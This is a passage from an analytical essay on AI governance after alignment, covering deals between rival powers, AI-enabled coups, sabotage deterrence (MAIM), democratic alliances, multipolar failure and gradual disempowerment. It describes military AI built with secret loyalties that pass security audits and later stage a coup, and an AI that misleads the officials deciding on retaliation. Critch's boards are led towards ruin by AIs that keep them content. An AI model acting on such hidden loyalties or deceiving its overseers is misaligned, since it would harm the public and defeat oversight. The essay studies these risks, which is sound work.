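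A secure lead can make a bargain harder to reach. Suppose a rival thinks it has a 40% chance of winning if it refuses a deal. The leader offers it half of the benefits of AI, and the rival thinks there is a 90% chance that the leader will keep its word. The offer is worth 45% of the benefits to the rival, so it accepts. Now suppose the leader pulls further ahead, and the rival's chance of winning falls to 20%. The rival also has less power to punish a broken promise. If it now thinks there is only a 30% chance that the leader will keep its word, the same offer is worth 15%, so it refuses.

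The leader could use threats to make refusing worse for the rival, but that carries the same dangers as a pivotal act. It could instead negotiate earlier, while each side can still hurt the other by walking away. The leader may have to accept a smaller share of the benefits, but the rival will have more reason to believe the deal will last.

Kokotajlo wants work on such a deal to start long before anyone has superintelligence. He told Rodriguez that the United States and China can't rely on trust, because each will worry that the other has a secret data centre. He called for much more investment in hardware that would let each side check how the other is using its chips without learning its secrets. He thought it would be relatively easy to establish where the chips are and whether they are on. Finding out what they are computing, cheaply and without exposing state secrets, would take more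 research. A company that expects to bargain from strength would need that research finished before it made its offer.

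## Would governments and the public accept one developer in control?

A developer that could protect the world from dangerous AI would be more powerful than most governments, though nobody would have voted for it. Its leaders might abuse that power, its own government might want it for itself, and rival states might attack the project before it succeeded. Good alignment work doesn't remove these dangers and makes some of them worse.

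### A coup without soldiers

Seizing a country has always taken a lot of people, as Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, explained in Patel's podcast interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. People are roughly equal in physical strength, so one person can't overpower everyone else, and a criminal can't use stolen money to make copies of himself. A would-be dictator therefore needs a large coalition, including soldiers and police drawn from the wider population. He has to keep offering them something, and they are less likely to shoot at protesters whose anger they share. This doesn't always protect the majority, since plenty of governments have ruled with the support of a favoured minority, but a government is in serious trouble once its soldiers and police turn against it.

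AI could free rulers from this dependence. Shulman mentioned that somebody had reversed a GPT model's political leanings with a little extra training on conservative text. If developers could set an AI's real motives as easily as its behaviour, whoever controlled the training could decide what the army and police were loyal to.

In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power in an established democracy. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into the systems it supplies, such as military robots that pass every security test and then carry out a coup once the army has deployed them. Or a few insiders could keep the best AI to themselves and use it for strategy, persuasion, hacking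 and weapons design until they were strong enough to take over.

The single-developer strategy deliberately gives one company an AI that nobody else can match, which creates the conditions for an insider coup. Aligning the AI with the developer's intentions does not protect against such a coup. A Friendly AI in Yudkowsky's sense might refuse to take part, but a company that could build a Friendly AI could probably also build an obedient one.

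Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to set and enforce rules against this kind of misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most advanced systems with several independent parties. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Using several suppliers would make a hidden loyalty in one company's product less likely to give anyone control of the whole army.

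These are sensible precautions, but some of them conflict with the strategy. A government can't buy from several suppliers if only one company has the technology, and a company that shares its best system gives up some control over it. Audits have the same weakness as alignment tests, and a secret loyalty may be harder to find than an accidental flaw because someone competent has tried to hide it.

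A coup of this kind might also be permanent. Shulman gave the example of a democracy in which one election in 50 produces a dictator, who then programs AI police to enforce his rule forever. At those odds, a country would have about a 36% chance of getting through 50 elections without a dictator. Countries that recovered from dictatorships in the past usually did so because the regime lost the support of people it needed.

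### The developer's own government

A company's data centres, staff and electricity supply are in some country, and that country's government has strong reason to step in before the company can defeat its army. The government may also want the technology for itself. Shulman pictured the leading companies under a common set of rules in the United States and allied countries, with government safety inspections before any training run much larger than earlier ones. He thought it extremely important for governments to limit racing, because companies whose progress is only months apart would each be tempted to take a risk that falls on everyone.

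He was less sure that governments would judge the risk well. When he spoke to Patel, two of the best-known founders of modern AI disagreed sharply. Geoffrey Hinton was warning of human extinction, while Yann LeCun mostly dismissed the danger. An official who cared only about staying ahead of other countries would have a reason to promote LeCun's view. Even a regulator who took the danger seriously might set the safety standard too low for fear that somebody else would catch up.

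In 2026, American authorities tested and sued AI companies but did not take over the leading ones. CAISI's evaluations, California's lawsuit against OpenAI and OpenAI's call for mandatory safety documentation suggest a move towards closer oversight, but none authorizes one company to take charge of everyone's safety.

A government takeover of the company would reduce the risk of a coup by its executives but increase the risk of one by officials. A head of state who already commands the army and gains exclusive use of the best AI would need fewer accomplices than a chief executive would. Courts and legislatures could still restrain him if they acted before he replaced the people who enforce their decisions.

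Other countries would notice as well. Hendrycks and colleagues warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that an American "Manhattan Project" for AI, modelled on the secret programme that built the atomic bomb, would provoke rivals. An earlier paper, *The Manhattan Trap* by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that a national race raises the risks of war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*. A race could damage democracy in the winning country even if its AI worked perfectly.

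The public's consent matters practically as well as morally. Until AI can run the chip factories, power stations and armed forces, a developer depends on the people who do. They can refuse to help, vote for restrictions or resign, but these actions will give them less influence as AI takes over their work. Any public say in how much power one company gets therefore probably has to come early.

### Why rivals might attack first

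Hendrycks and colleagues argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting the rival use it to achieve dominance. They call the standoff they expect Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a country with sole access to superhuman AI scientists might invent weapons that defeat even a nuclear arsenal. Its rivals couldn't rely on its promises. American assurances of peaceful intent would not comfort Russia, for example. They think a country would most likely pull far ahead through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research with no human involvement. This might also produce an AI that nobody can control, which would alarm even the country's allies.

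Sabotage also looks feasible today. The largest data centres are too big and hot to hide underground easily, security at most AI companies is poor, and a powerful state could cut off supplies of the best chips for months or years. A worried state could begin with covert sabotage, move on to overt cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to make these steps clear in advance, discuss what would trigger them, and develop ways to inspect one another's projects. They hope that fear of sabotage will eventually push states into enforceable agreements.

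A rival state would have reason to fear that a single developer's AI might escape control, or that it might work exactly as the company and its government want. Proof of alignment would address only the first fear, and could make the second worse.

It is much less clear that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states can't observe one another's progress well enough for it to work. Chips and data centres are visible, but a better algorithm is harder to see and may matter just as much. DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. A breakthrough could also come too fast for spies to report, or in one of many scattered laboratories. Spies who can watch a rival's progress can often steal its work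 too, so the rival will try to keep all spies out.

Poor information is especially dangerous when real threats are rare. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a rival is making a dash for superintelligence, and that intelligence agencies notice 90% of real dashes but also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. About 84% of their alarms would be false. A government might attack anyway if it thought waiting could mean permanent defeat, and the other side, knowing this, might strike first.

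Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They also point out that, in most forecasts, a recursion would take months or years, not days, to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react. The first reply seems right, but it is more a reason to avoid the race than to feel safe under MAIM.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They argue that a country that stops its project voluntarily loses roughly what it would lose in an attack, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid one. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage is useful even against a country that can't be deterred, because that country has to spend money on defences and may choose safer kinds of research. That would gain time, which is a smaller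 benefit than deterrence.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether one state could gain a decisive lead when China and the United States are only months apart, as Hendrycks and Khoja report. If no state could, rivals would have less to fear from each other's projects. But the single-developer strategy would also be in trouble, because its success often depends on such a lead.

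*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to explain why nuclear deterrence may be a poor guide. Let *V* be the value of winning, π the chance that a nuclear first strike destroys the enemy's weapons, *D* the damage if it fails and the enemy retaliates, and *I* the cost of striking. A strike breaks even when

$$\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}.$$

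With π at 0.5 and *I* at 10, the prize has to be worth more than 120 if *D* is 100, and more than 1,020 if *D* is 1,000. The worse nuclear war would be, the harder it is to justify starting one. In the paper's AI race, however, a country that waits doesn't make a catastrophe any less likely, because its rival may cause one anyway. So *D* drops out of the calculation, and a country will race for the same prize however bad the disaster could be. This is probably too pessimistic, since a country that stopped would remove one source of danger and might let the other slow down. MAIM is meant to make waiting safer by letting the country that waits disable its rival's project.

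The security that a company needs to protect its AI from theft could also make MAIM less stable, because many of the same defences would keep out saboteurs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation, but a company would struggle to stay vulnerable to foreign sabotage without also exposing itself to theft.

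Some researchers at RAND, an American think tank, would rather make both sides feel less vulnerable. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on the measures that stabilised the Cold War, because a country that can ride out an attack has less need to strike first. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance instead of threatening preventive war. This approach seems safer than relying on military force, but resilience alone won't reassure a country that expects its rival to dominate it completely.

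Nobody knows which of these arrangements would hold. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that mutual threats of sabotage could arise by default if sabotage is easy enough, but it expresses considerable uncertainty about how stable they would be. It would be reckless for a developer to assume that rivals won't attack, though an attack isn't certain.

### An alliance of democracies

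Amodei proposes that democracies deal with hostile rivals by getting ahead in AI and staying ahead. In a plan he calls the "entente", a coalition of democracies secures its supply of chips, develops AI quickly and slows its adversaries by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment. It uses AI to build military superiority and offers to share AI's benefits with countries that support it. As more countries join, the remaining adversaries become isolated, until they are better off accepting the same offer and giving up the competition. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the democracies' strong position at the end of the Cold War.

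The entente would give a leading company some public backing and perhaps a longer lead. But even with an AI company at its centre, the plan depends on politics. It requires export controls, military planning and an alliance that agrees on how to share the benefits, all before anyone has won.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist whose group works on AI safety, criticizes the plan in *The Hopium Wars*. He argues that if the West races to build AGI, China almost certainly will too, and both will neglect safety. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls this one a "suicide race" because he thinks that people are closer to building AGI than to controlling it, and that everyone loses if anyone builds it too early.

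He wants countries to pursue "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people achieve specific goals. Each country would set binding safety standards out of self-interest, as most already do for medicines and aircraft. It would not allow more general AI until the developer could give a quantitative safety guarantee. The United States and China would then have a reason to align their standards and press other countries to adopt them.

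Tegmark's argument is strongest if alignment is unsolved. A government that believed its leading company had solved it would think it could win the race, and Tegmark's appeal to self-interest would be much less persuasive. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause. It discusses the view that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather pause if it could count on the other to do the same.

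Progress on alignment could make a pause harder to agree on, unless it also made a shared pause more valuable or states were able to punish whoever broke it. Suppose two states each value a shared pause at 10, a shared race at 2, and pausing while the other races at 0. If racing while the other pauses is worth 7, because the winner might lose control of its AI, a state does better to pause whenever it thinks the other is more than 40% likely to pause. If better alignment raises that value from 7 to 12, the state does better to race whatever the other does.

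People who accept Tegmark's reasoning can still prefer the entente if they fear dictatorship more than loss of control. One commenter on *The Hopium Wars* thought this was the main disagreement, and guessed that Amodei puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5–25% but the risk of permanent authoritarianism, if nobody acts to prevent it, at 50–75%. Whether or not Amodei holds these views, someone who did would have good reason to want democracies to win. Amodei's later call for a slowdown suggests he doesn't think the democracies have to move as fast as possible.

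An entente could also raise the risk of a conventional war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a plan that depends on controlling the chip supply makes the island matter more to both sides.

### What supporters of concentrated control can say

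Supporters can reply that a few companies are easier to oversee than many, because inspectors can get to know three companies and their data centres but not thousands. Arnold's objection to MAIM partly supports this, because he expects spies to struggle with AI research scattered across many laboratories. If everyone knew that only one project could build superintelligence, governments could concentrate on that project. But they would need access to it and the power to stop it, and the company or its government would have to grant both in advance.

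A developer could also limit its own power. It could train its AI to refuse orders to seize power, require several independent people to approve dangerous uses, and promise to hand control to an elected government or an international body once the immediate danger had passed. This would be much better than trusting the founder's good character. But a company that can retrain its AI can train it to stop refusing, and if the company is powerful enough to protect the world, it may also be able to break its promise. Outsiders therefore need to hold some of the controls themselves, ideally before the AI is so powerful that someone would want to take those controls back.

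The best argument for accepting one developer in control is that the alternatives also concentrate power or create other dangers. Amodei's coalition would have military superiority over everyone else. Tegmark's plan has the United States and China "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world". MAIM gives a veto to states capable of cyberattacks and missile strikes, and spreading powerful AI widely creates its own dangers. People who object to one developer in control therefore have to say who should have control instead. Even so, two governments that inspect each other, or a company that answers to courts and outside auditors, would be easier to correct than a single company with no outside oversight.

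On this evidence, a developer following this strategy would still have to deal with geopolitics, but before deployment. While it is still trying to make its AI safe, it needs its government not to take over, its rivals not to attack and enough of the public to cooperate. It might avoid these negotiations if it could work in secret and AI improved too suddenly for anyone to react. But a secret project with an unmatched AI and no outside oversight is also where a coup would be easiest.

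## What can still go wrong when every AI serves its owner faithfully?

Alignment is a relationship between one AI and whoever directs it. If a developer solved alignment and its method spread everywhere, no AI would have dangerous aims of its own, but the people directing AIs would still want incompatible things. Some would be reckless or cruel, and even the decent ones could together produce an outcome that none of them chose. Premise 6 holds only if these problems are small or people can leave their AIs to solve them.

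### From one owner to many

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020) treat the use of AI as delegation, and classify it by how many humans delegate and how many AI systems they delegate to. In single/single delegation, one person, or one institution united enough to count as a person, directs one system. In multi/multi delegation, many people or institutions direct many systems. Most of the technical safety research Critch and Krueger knew of was about the single/single case, which is already a hard problem.

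Critch and Krueger's "multiplicity thesis" holds that a single/single success, in which one AI system serves one stakeholder, would probably not last long. Outsiders would want a share in the control of a powerful AI. Its creators might disagree about how to use it, particularly if they hadn't quite expected to succeed and so had never settled the question. They could also make money by selling copies, and rival researchers who saw what the system could do would try to build their own. A company with a monopoly on the system and custody of it can delay the copies and imitations for a while, but it would still face outsiders' demands and disputes among its founders.

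They also describe how two harmless systems could combine into a dangerous one. Group A runs a powerful AI that lacks one key ability. Group B publishes an algorithm, and A's system finds it and uses it to gain that ability. Nobody has checked whether the more powerful system is safe, and neither group is solely responsible for it. So a method that aligned each system at release would also have to keep working as the systems learned from one another.

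Critch and Krueger don't claim to know whether people with good single/single AI would cope. An optimist can point to the Montreal Protocol, which countries signed in 1987 to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. A pessimist can point to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which Critch and Krueger attribute to competing traders' use of algorithms, or to the generals of the First World War, whose tactics lagged behind their weapons. Critch and Krueger conclude that researchers should work on multi/multi delegation before anyone needs the results. Leads in AI have lasted weeks or months, far less than the 14 years it took to get the Montreal Protocol.

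### More holders, more chances

Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) describes the most direct way for aligned AI to end in disaster. Herd expects the first artificial general intelligences to follow orders, because obedience is probably easier to build than good values and because people who run AI projects like power. He also expects a fairly slow takeoff, in which the first holder can't easily stop others from building their own. It would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking and then monitor the world for new ones. This might fail or start a nuclear war, and the holder's leaders might not dare to try.

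Herd fears that as the technology spreads, someone will eventually tell an AI to hide, build its own factories, improve itself and take over. That AI would be perfectly aligned with the person who gave the order. Everyone else knows this could happen, and whoever attacks first probably wins. He compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once, with more players joining all the time.

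The number of holders matters because each one adds risk. Suppose each holder has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. With one holder, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 10%. With ten holders whose risks are independent, it is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

Real holders' risks would be correlated. If everyone used models from the same few suppliers, one flaw could affect them all at once. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* describes a small version of this problem, in which AI agents with the same weaknesses can all go wrong on the same unusual input, and their agreement looks like confirmation to a human supervisor. If ten holders always failed together, the chance of catastrophe over the decade would be 10%, the same as with one holder.

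Independent risks are worse than shared flaws if a single failure is fatal, because they create more separate chances of one. But if healthy AIs can contain a bad one, shared flaws are much worse, because they might leave no healthy AI to do it. When the risks are independent, the chance that all ten holders fail in the same decade is less than one in a billion.

Other dangers arise between holders. Three holders form three pairs, and ten form 45. If each pair had a 0.2% chance per year of starting a catastrophic war, the chance of one within ten years would be about 6% with three holders and 59% with ten. On this assumption, stopping at three holders is much safer than stopping at ten, even if stopping at one is impossible.

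The 1% figure is invented, and the results depend heavily on it. Herd compares powerful AI with nuclear weapons, which nine countries have held since North Korea's first test in 2006. If each had run an independent 1% risk per year, the world would have had only about a 16% chance of getting through the next 20 years. The world did survive, so the true nuclear risk was probably lower, though anyone alive to look back would see survival whatever the risk had been. Powerful AI might be harder to contain than nuclear weapons, because anyone with the weights and enough computers can run another copy.

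The risk could also fall as defences improve. If each holder's risk started at 1% and halved every year, ten holders would have about an 18% chance of catastrophe over the decade instead of 63%. On this assumption, delay is valuable if people use the time to lower the yearly risk before the number of holders rises.

One commenter objected that if whoever attacks first wins, as Herd argues, the first holder should be able to stop the spread by attacking, so stopping it can't be that hard. Herd replied that an attack could succeed and still be bloody, so decent holders might put it off until a worse one attacked. Another commenter doubted that attackers have such a large advantage outside biology. This is probably the more important objection, because if defenders can usually survive a first strike, there is much less reason to hurry.

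Two days after posting, Herd added that he now thought the danger so obvious that the first holders would probably attempt a pivotal act before self-improving AI spread, even at great risk. He also thought the world could survive a handful of superintelligent AIs under a few governments, but not indefinitely unless the AIs found new ways to coordinate. He hopes the first holders will see the danger, declare a global moratorium on further development, share the benefits widely and enforce the deal with as little force as possible. That deal would itself be a Plan B, improvised in an emergency by people who had been competing until then.

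### Wars between obedient machines

Herd's attacker wants a war, but aligned AIs might also start one that nobody wanted. Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) is about multipolar worlds, in which several actors hold comparably powerful AI. In one of its stories, two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each threatens total retaliation to deter an attack. One country's system malfunctions and falsely reports an attack. In one version the system retaliates automatically, in another it misleads the officials who make the decision, and in both everyone dies.

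Better sensors would make this accident less likely, but the threats that turned an error into a war would remain. A commenter on the post described a version without a malfunction. Each country's AI honestly believes a hair-trigger threat is the best way to protect its country, and persuades its leaders to make one. The AIs are good at many things but bad at judging each other's resolve. In a crisis, both carry out their threats, and events move too fast for anyone to intervene.

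Critics replied that an AI trusted with such a decision should be able to forecast the danger and warn its owners. They doubted that leaders would hand irreversible control to a system that couldn't. This reply works if leaders know how competent their systems are. But leaders may see an AI outperform their staff at almost everything and assume it is equally good at avoiding wars, an ability nobody has been able to test.

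Today's AI agents have trouble coordinating even when they are on the same side. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a study of 1,600 recorded runs of AI agent teams on seven software frameworks, which found 14 ways such teams fail. The study is about unreliable software, so it can't be used to estimate how often national AIs would blunder into a war. But it is a reason to doubt that agents will work well together just because each works well alone.

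### The production web

Critch's best-known story involves no war and no malicious people. Companies buy AI software that helps managers run their businesses. It works so well that managers automate most of their own jobs, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies can deal faster with one another than with companies run by people. Soon the automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and robotics form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.

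These companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so auditors lose the paper trail. The public gets cheap goods and has no legal case for harm. Even the companies' boards can no longer tell whether the machines are serving people or only keeping them happy. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen run out.

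Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate too and regulators demand better reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or decline. The ending stays the same because competition drives every version. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up. It may be easier to change the whole group's mind than that one person's.

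He concludes that making each AI care about human survival is valuable but probably not enough. People would also have to reduce the competitive pressure, for example by finding ways for companies to cooperate more.

Readers objected that the AIs in these stories don't serve their owners at all, since shareholders need to eat and breathe. A faithful AI running a company would tell its board where things were heading, look for a deal with the other companies and put real effort into securing food and air. If the AIs see the disaster coming and do none of this, they are misaligned in the ordinary sense, and better alignment would prevent the disaster.

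Critch answered by describing how a faithful AI might become less faithful. At first, the AI that runs a company meets often with its board, which corrects it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer. The AI warns that it will then follow the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law makes agreement harder. The critics still called the result misalignment, because the AI keeps its board content while leading it towards ruin.

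This disagreement is partly about what "aligned" means. The critics call an AI aligned if it meets a threshold, while Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, and small shortfalls add up. An AI that makes the right choice 99.99% of the time will almost certainly make a wrong one over a million choices.

Critch and his critics also disagree about how much a company or country loses by looking after people. Suppose two groups start equally rich and earn the same return, but one spends 1% of its wealth each year on human welfare while the other reinvests everything. After 50 years, the first group still holds about 38% of their combined wealth. If it has to spend 10% a year, its share falls to about 0.5%. Critch's critics thought the cost would be tiny, which seems right in the long run, since a fast-growing economy could support everyone with a shrinking share of its output. Critch worried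 about the early years, when the cost is a larger share of output and a small disadvantage could decide who survives.

The critics also noted that the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced about two-fifths of the world's output, and that AI and computing were even more concentrated. They argued that if honest AI advisers warned that everyone was about to die, these countries' governments would have the power and the motive to intervene. Critch was less confident, and in the same discussion he put the chance of human extinction this century through a race to the bottom between two or more cultures at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single AI system or group at no more than about 3%.

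The critics seem right about the end of the story, because AIs that really care about their owners would be unlikely to let the oxygen run out. But Critch's account of the boards is plausible, so solving alignment once may not be enough. Owners can later give up some alignment for speed, and a rival who does so puts pressure on everyone else to do the same.

### Can well-meaning people keep up?

A more general reply to these worries is that people with aligned AI can do anything their rivals can. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) considers the idea that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain long-run influence, a similarly sized group of humans could use an equivalent one to gain about as much. The name comes from proofs that the first player in certain symmetrical games can't be at a disadvantage, because any winning plan the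 second player had would also be available to the first.

If the assumption is true, people who start with 95% of the world's resources and have good AI should end up with roughly 95% of the influence. A small number of bad actors, human or machine, would then be a nuisance but not a threat to everyone's future.

Christiano used the assumption for the sake of argument and listed several ways it could fail. Some goals are easier for AIs to pursue than others because people can easily check progress towards them. Profit, for example, is easier to measure than a good life. Groups with simple goals may also find it easier to unite. Humans are also fragile, so a group that wants living people to enjoy the future has to keep them alive and sane in the meantime, while a rival that only wants to expand does not.

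A side that cares less about avoiding catastrophe can also exploit one that cares more. Suppose two powers have equally good AI. The careful one values winning at 10, a world run by its rival at 7 and a catastrophe at 0. The ruthless one values winning at 10 and the other two outcomes at 0. Either can attack, with a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything. If neither attacks, each has an even chance of winning.

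If the careful power waits, its rival will attack, because attacking is worth 6 to the rival and waiting is worth only 5. The careful power can therefore expect 4.2 from waiting, 6 from attacking first and 7 from surrendering. It surrenders, as a faithful AI would have advised, even though it had every option its rival had.

In a discussion of the assumption with Christiano, Wei Dai argued that an AI that respects its owner's wishes also follows the mistaken ones, so it may do worse than an AI that pursues its own goal without interference. He added that people might fail to copy a rival's strategy because they can't understand it. Christiano replied that he had in mind an owner who asks the AI to make money and to keep the owner in control of it, not one who dictates each step. That helps if owners ask for the right things. But Christiano also said that even when researchers understand alignment,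 people may hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

A more basic limit is that the assumption is only about groups of similar size, so even if it holds, people have influence in proportion to what they already have. Someone who has little besides the ability to work gets little from a faithful AI once nobody needs to pay for human work.

### Losing influence without losing a fight

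In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) think that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any attack or any AI seeking power. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed people.

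About 60% of American GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. People earn money by doing things for one another, so businesses have to care what they want. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do harder ones, but AI could take over those too. Companies that insist on human oversight would lose business, and people would stop training for jobs they expected to disappear. In one model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would not show that workers are safe.

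Culture depends on people too, because ideas need human minds to spread. This limits how harmful ideas can be, since a belief that destroys its followers tends to disappear with them. AIs could create and spread ideas without that limit, and find out much faster which ones hold people's attention. In a small early example from Kulveit and colleagues, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile personality called Sydney in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, those texts ended up in later models' training data, and other companies' models could then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

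Obedient machines could carry out a coup, but they could also erode citizens' influence more slowly. States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives governments a reason to educate citizens and listen to them. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to do either, as some oil-rich states already show. Elections might continue, but AI systems would write laws that neither voters nor politicians could understand.

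Kulveit and colleagues don't expect these systems to correct one another. The state could make up for lost wages by taxing AI profits and sharing them out, but citizens who used to fund the government would then depend on it for their income, just as it stopped needing them. People might remain comfortable and lose only their say. In the worse case, AI-run industries would outbid them for land and energy, and they would struggle to afford necessities even in a very rich world.

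All this could happen while each AI does exactly what its user asks. A company that replaces its staff gets the savings it wanted, and a minister who asks for a better tax system gets one. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AIs with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent these outcomes, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a related one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, noting that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. That assumption may not hold, because mass unemployment might lead to strikes, bans or unrest long before people became powerless, and unrest could disrupt the chip factories and power supplies that AI development depends on. But companies and states would have a strong interest in keeping progress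 going, and voters might not object while they were getting richer.

Faithful AIs could also warn their owners. Millions of people could ask their AIs whether a policy would leave them powerless, and get honest answers. That would be a big improvement, since people often understood earlier social changes only afterwards. But knowing about a problem doesn't solve it if each company and country still loses by holding back alone. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that represent people's interests, along with limits on what AIs may own or decide. They expect the limits to be mainly stopgaps, because the more profit people give up by following a rule, the more reason they have to evade it, and because countries that adopt the rule may lose ground to those that don't.

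Gradual disempowerment is the least certain of these dangers, because it depends on how whole societies respond over many years. People with power would not all lose it at the same time. In the early stages, owners of AI companies would have more influence than ever and could try to protect other people's influence, if they wanted to. But ownership may not protect their own power for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which started the industrial revolution in a very strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

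### What one developer's head start would change

A developer that aligns its AI first can prevent proliferation for as long as it remains the only one with such an AI and keeps control of it. After that, it has only delayed the problem, unless it has used the time to reduce the harm that each new holder could do, by improving defences or reducing distrust. If the yearly risk of catastrophe per holder has fallen from 1% to 0.1%, ten holders would together have about a 10% chance of catastrophe over a decade, roughly the same as one holder at the original rate.

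Wars between AI-armed rivals could not start until a second comparable AI existed, though rivals might attack with ordinary weapons before then to stop the first one. Good alignment work would still help after that, by preventing wars that misaligned AIs might start for their own reasons. But rivals would still have disputes over territory or status, and would still threaten each other.

Even a developer with no rival would set off competition between companies as soon as it sold them access to its AI, because it would be supplying all the competitors. As the only supplier, though, it could impose the bargain that Critch's boards fail to reach. If every customer's AI had to stop for the same checks, no customer would lose business by accepting them. The arrangement would last until another supplier offered an AI without the checks, and governments or customers might object to one company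 setting such rules for the whole economy.

The head start would help least with the gradual loss of influence. A worker can lose a job to one company's AI as easily as to ten companies', and a government funded by a single AI company may care even less about its citizens. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), much of the work of managing this risk comes later, in how society adopts AI and whether people's basic needs are met. A developer could postpone the problem by keeping its AI out of the economy altogether, but it would then have to pay for its safety work some other way and explain to everyone else why they couldn't use the cures and cheap goods that a safe AI could provide.

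## Could aligned AI solve the coordination problems for us?

People who have aligned AI could still face a slow loss of influence or wars between obedient AIs, but they could ask their AI for help with these problems. If aligned AI turns out to be much better than today's diplomats and officials at reaching agreements, perhaps planning for coordination can wait until it exists.

### The case for waiting

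*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes, then criticises, the argument that alignment is the only thing worth working on today. According to this argument, misaligned superintelligent AI will take over, so treaties won't matter, and if the AI is aligned, people can use it to solve their other problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning in some cases. For example, if AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, searching for drugs by hand now will help patients only for the short time until then.

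AI could help states reach agreements, and might also check that they keep them. Suppose one country would accept inspections at up to 30 sites but offers only 10, while its rival would settle for 20 but demands 40. Any number from 20 to 30 would suit both, but neither wants to weaken its position by revealing its limit, so the talks may fail. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that each side could tell its secrets to an AI delegate. The delegates would negotiate, report only the deal, and forget everything else. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* adds that AI could make talks between many parties easier, because it can process large amounts of information quickly. To check compliance, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar discuss automated arms inspections that would not reveal confidential information in Forethought's *AI for civilizational sanity*, but they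 also ask whether such tools would lead to healthy cooperation or to collusion.

AI could advise leaders too. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman used Covid-19, which makes some people pessimistic about institutions, to show how AI might improve them. A trustworthy AI could have warned national leaders how the first outbreak might spread and how it would hurt them. Local officials afraid of blame could have cited its advice when they reported bad news. Politicians could have spent more on vaccines before anyone knew which ones would work, because voters would have known the AI recommended it.

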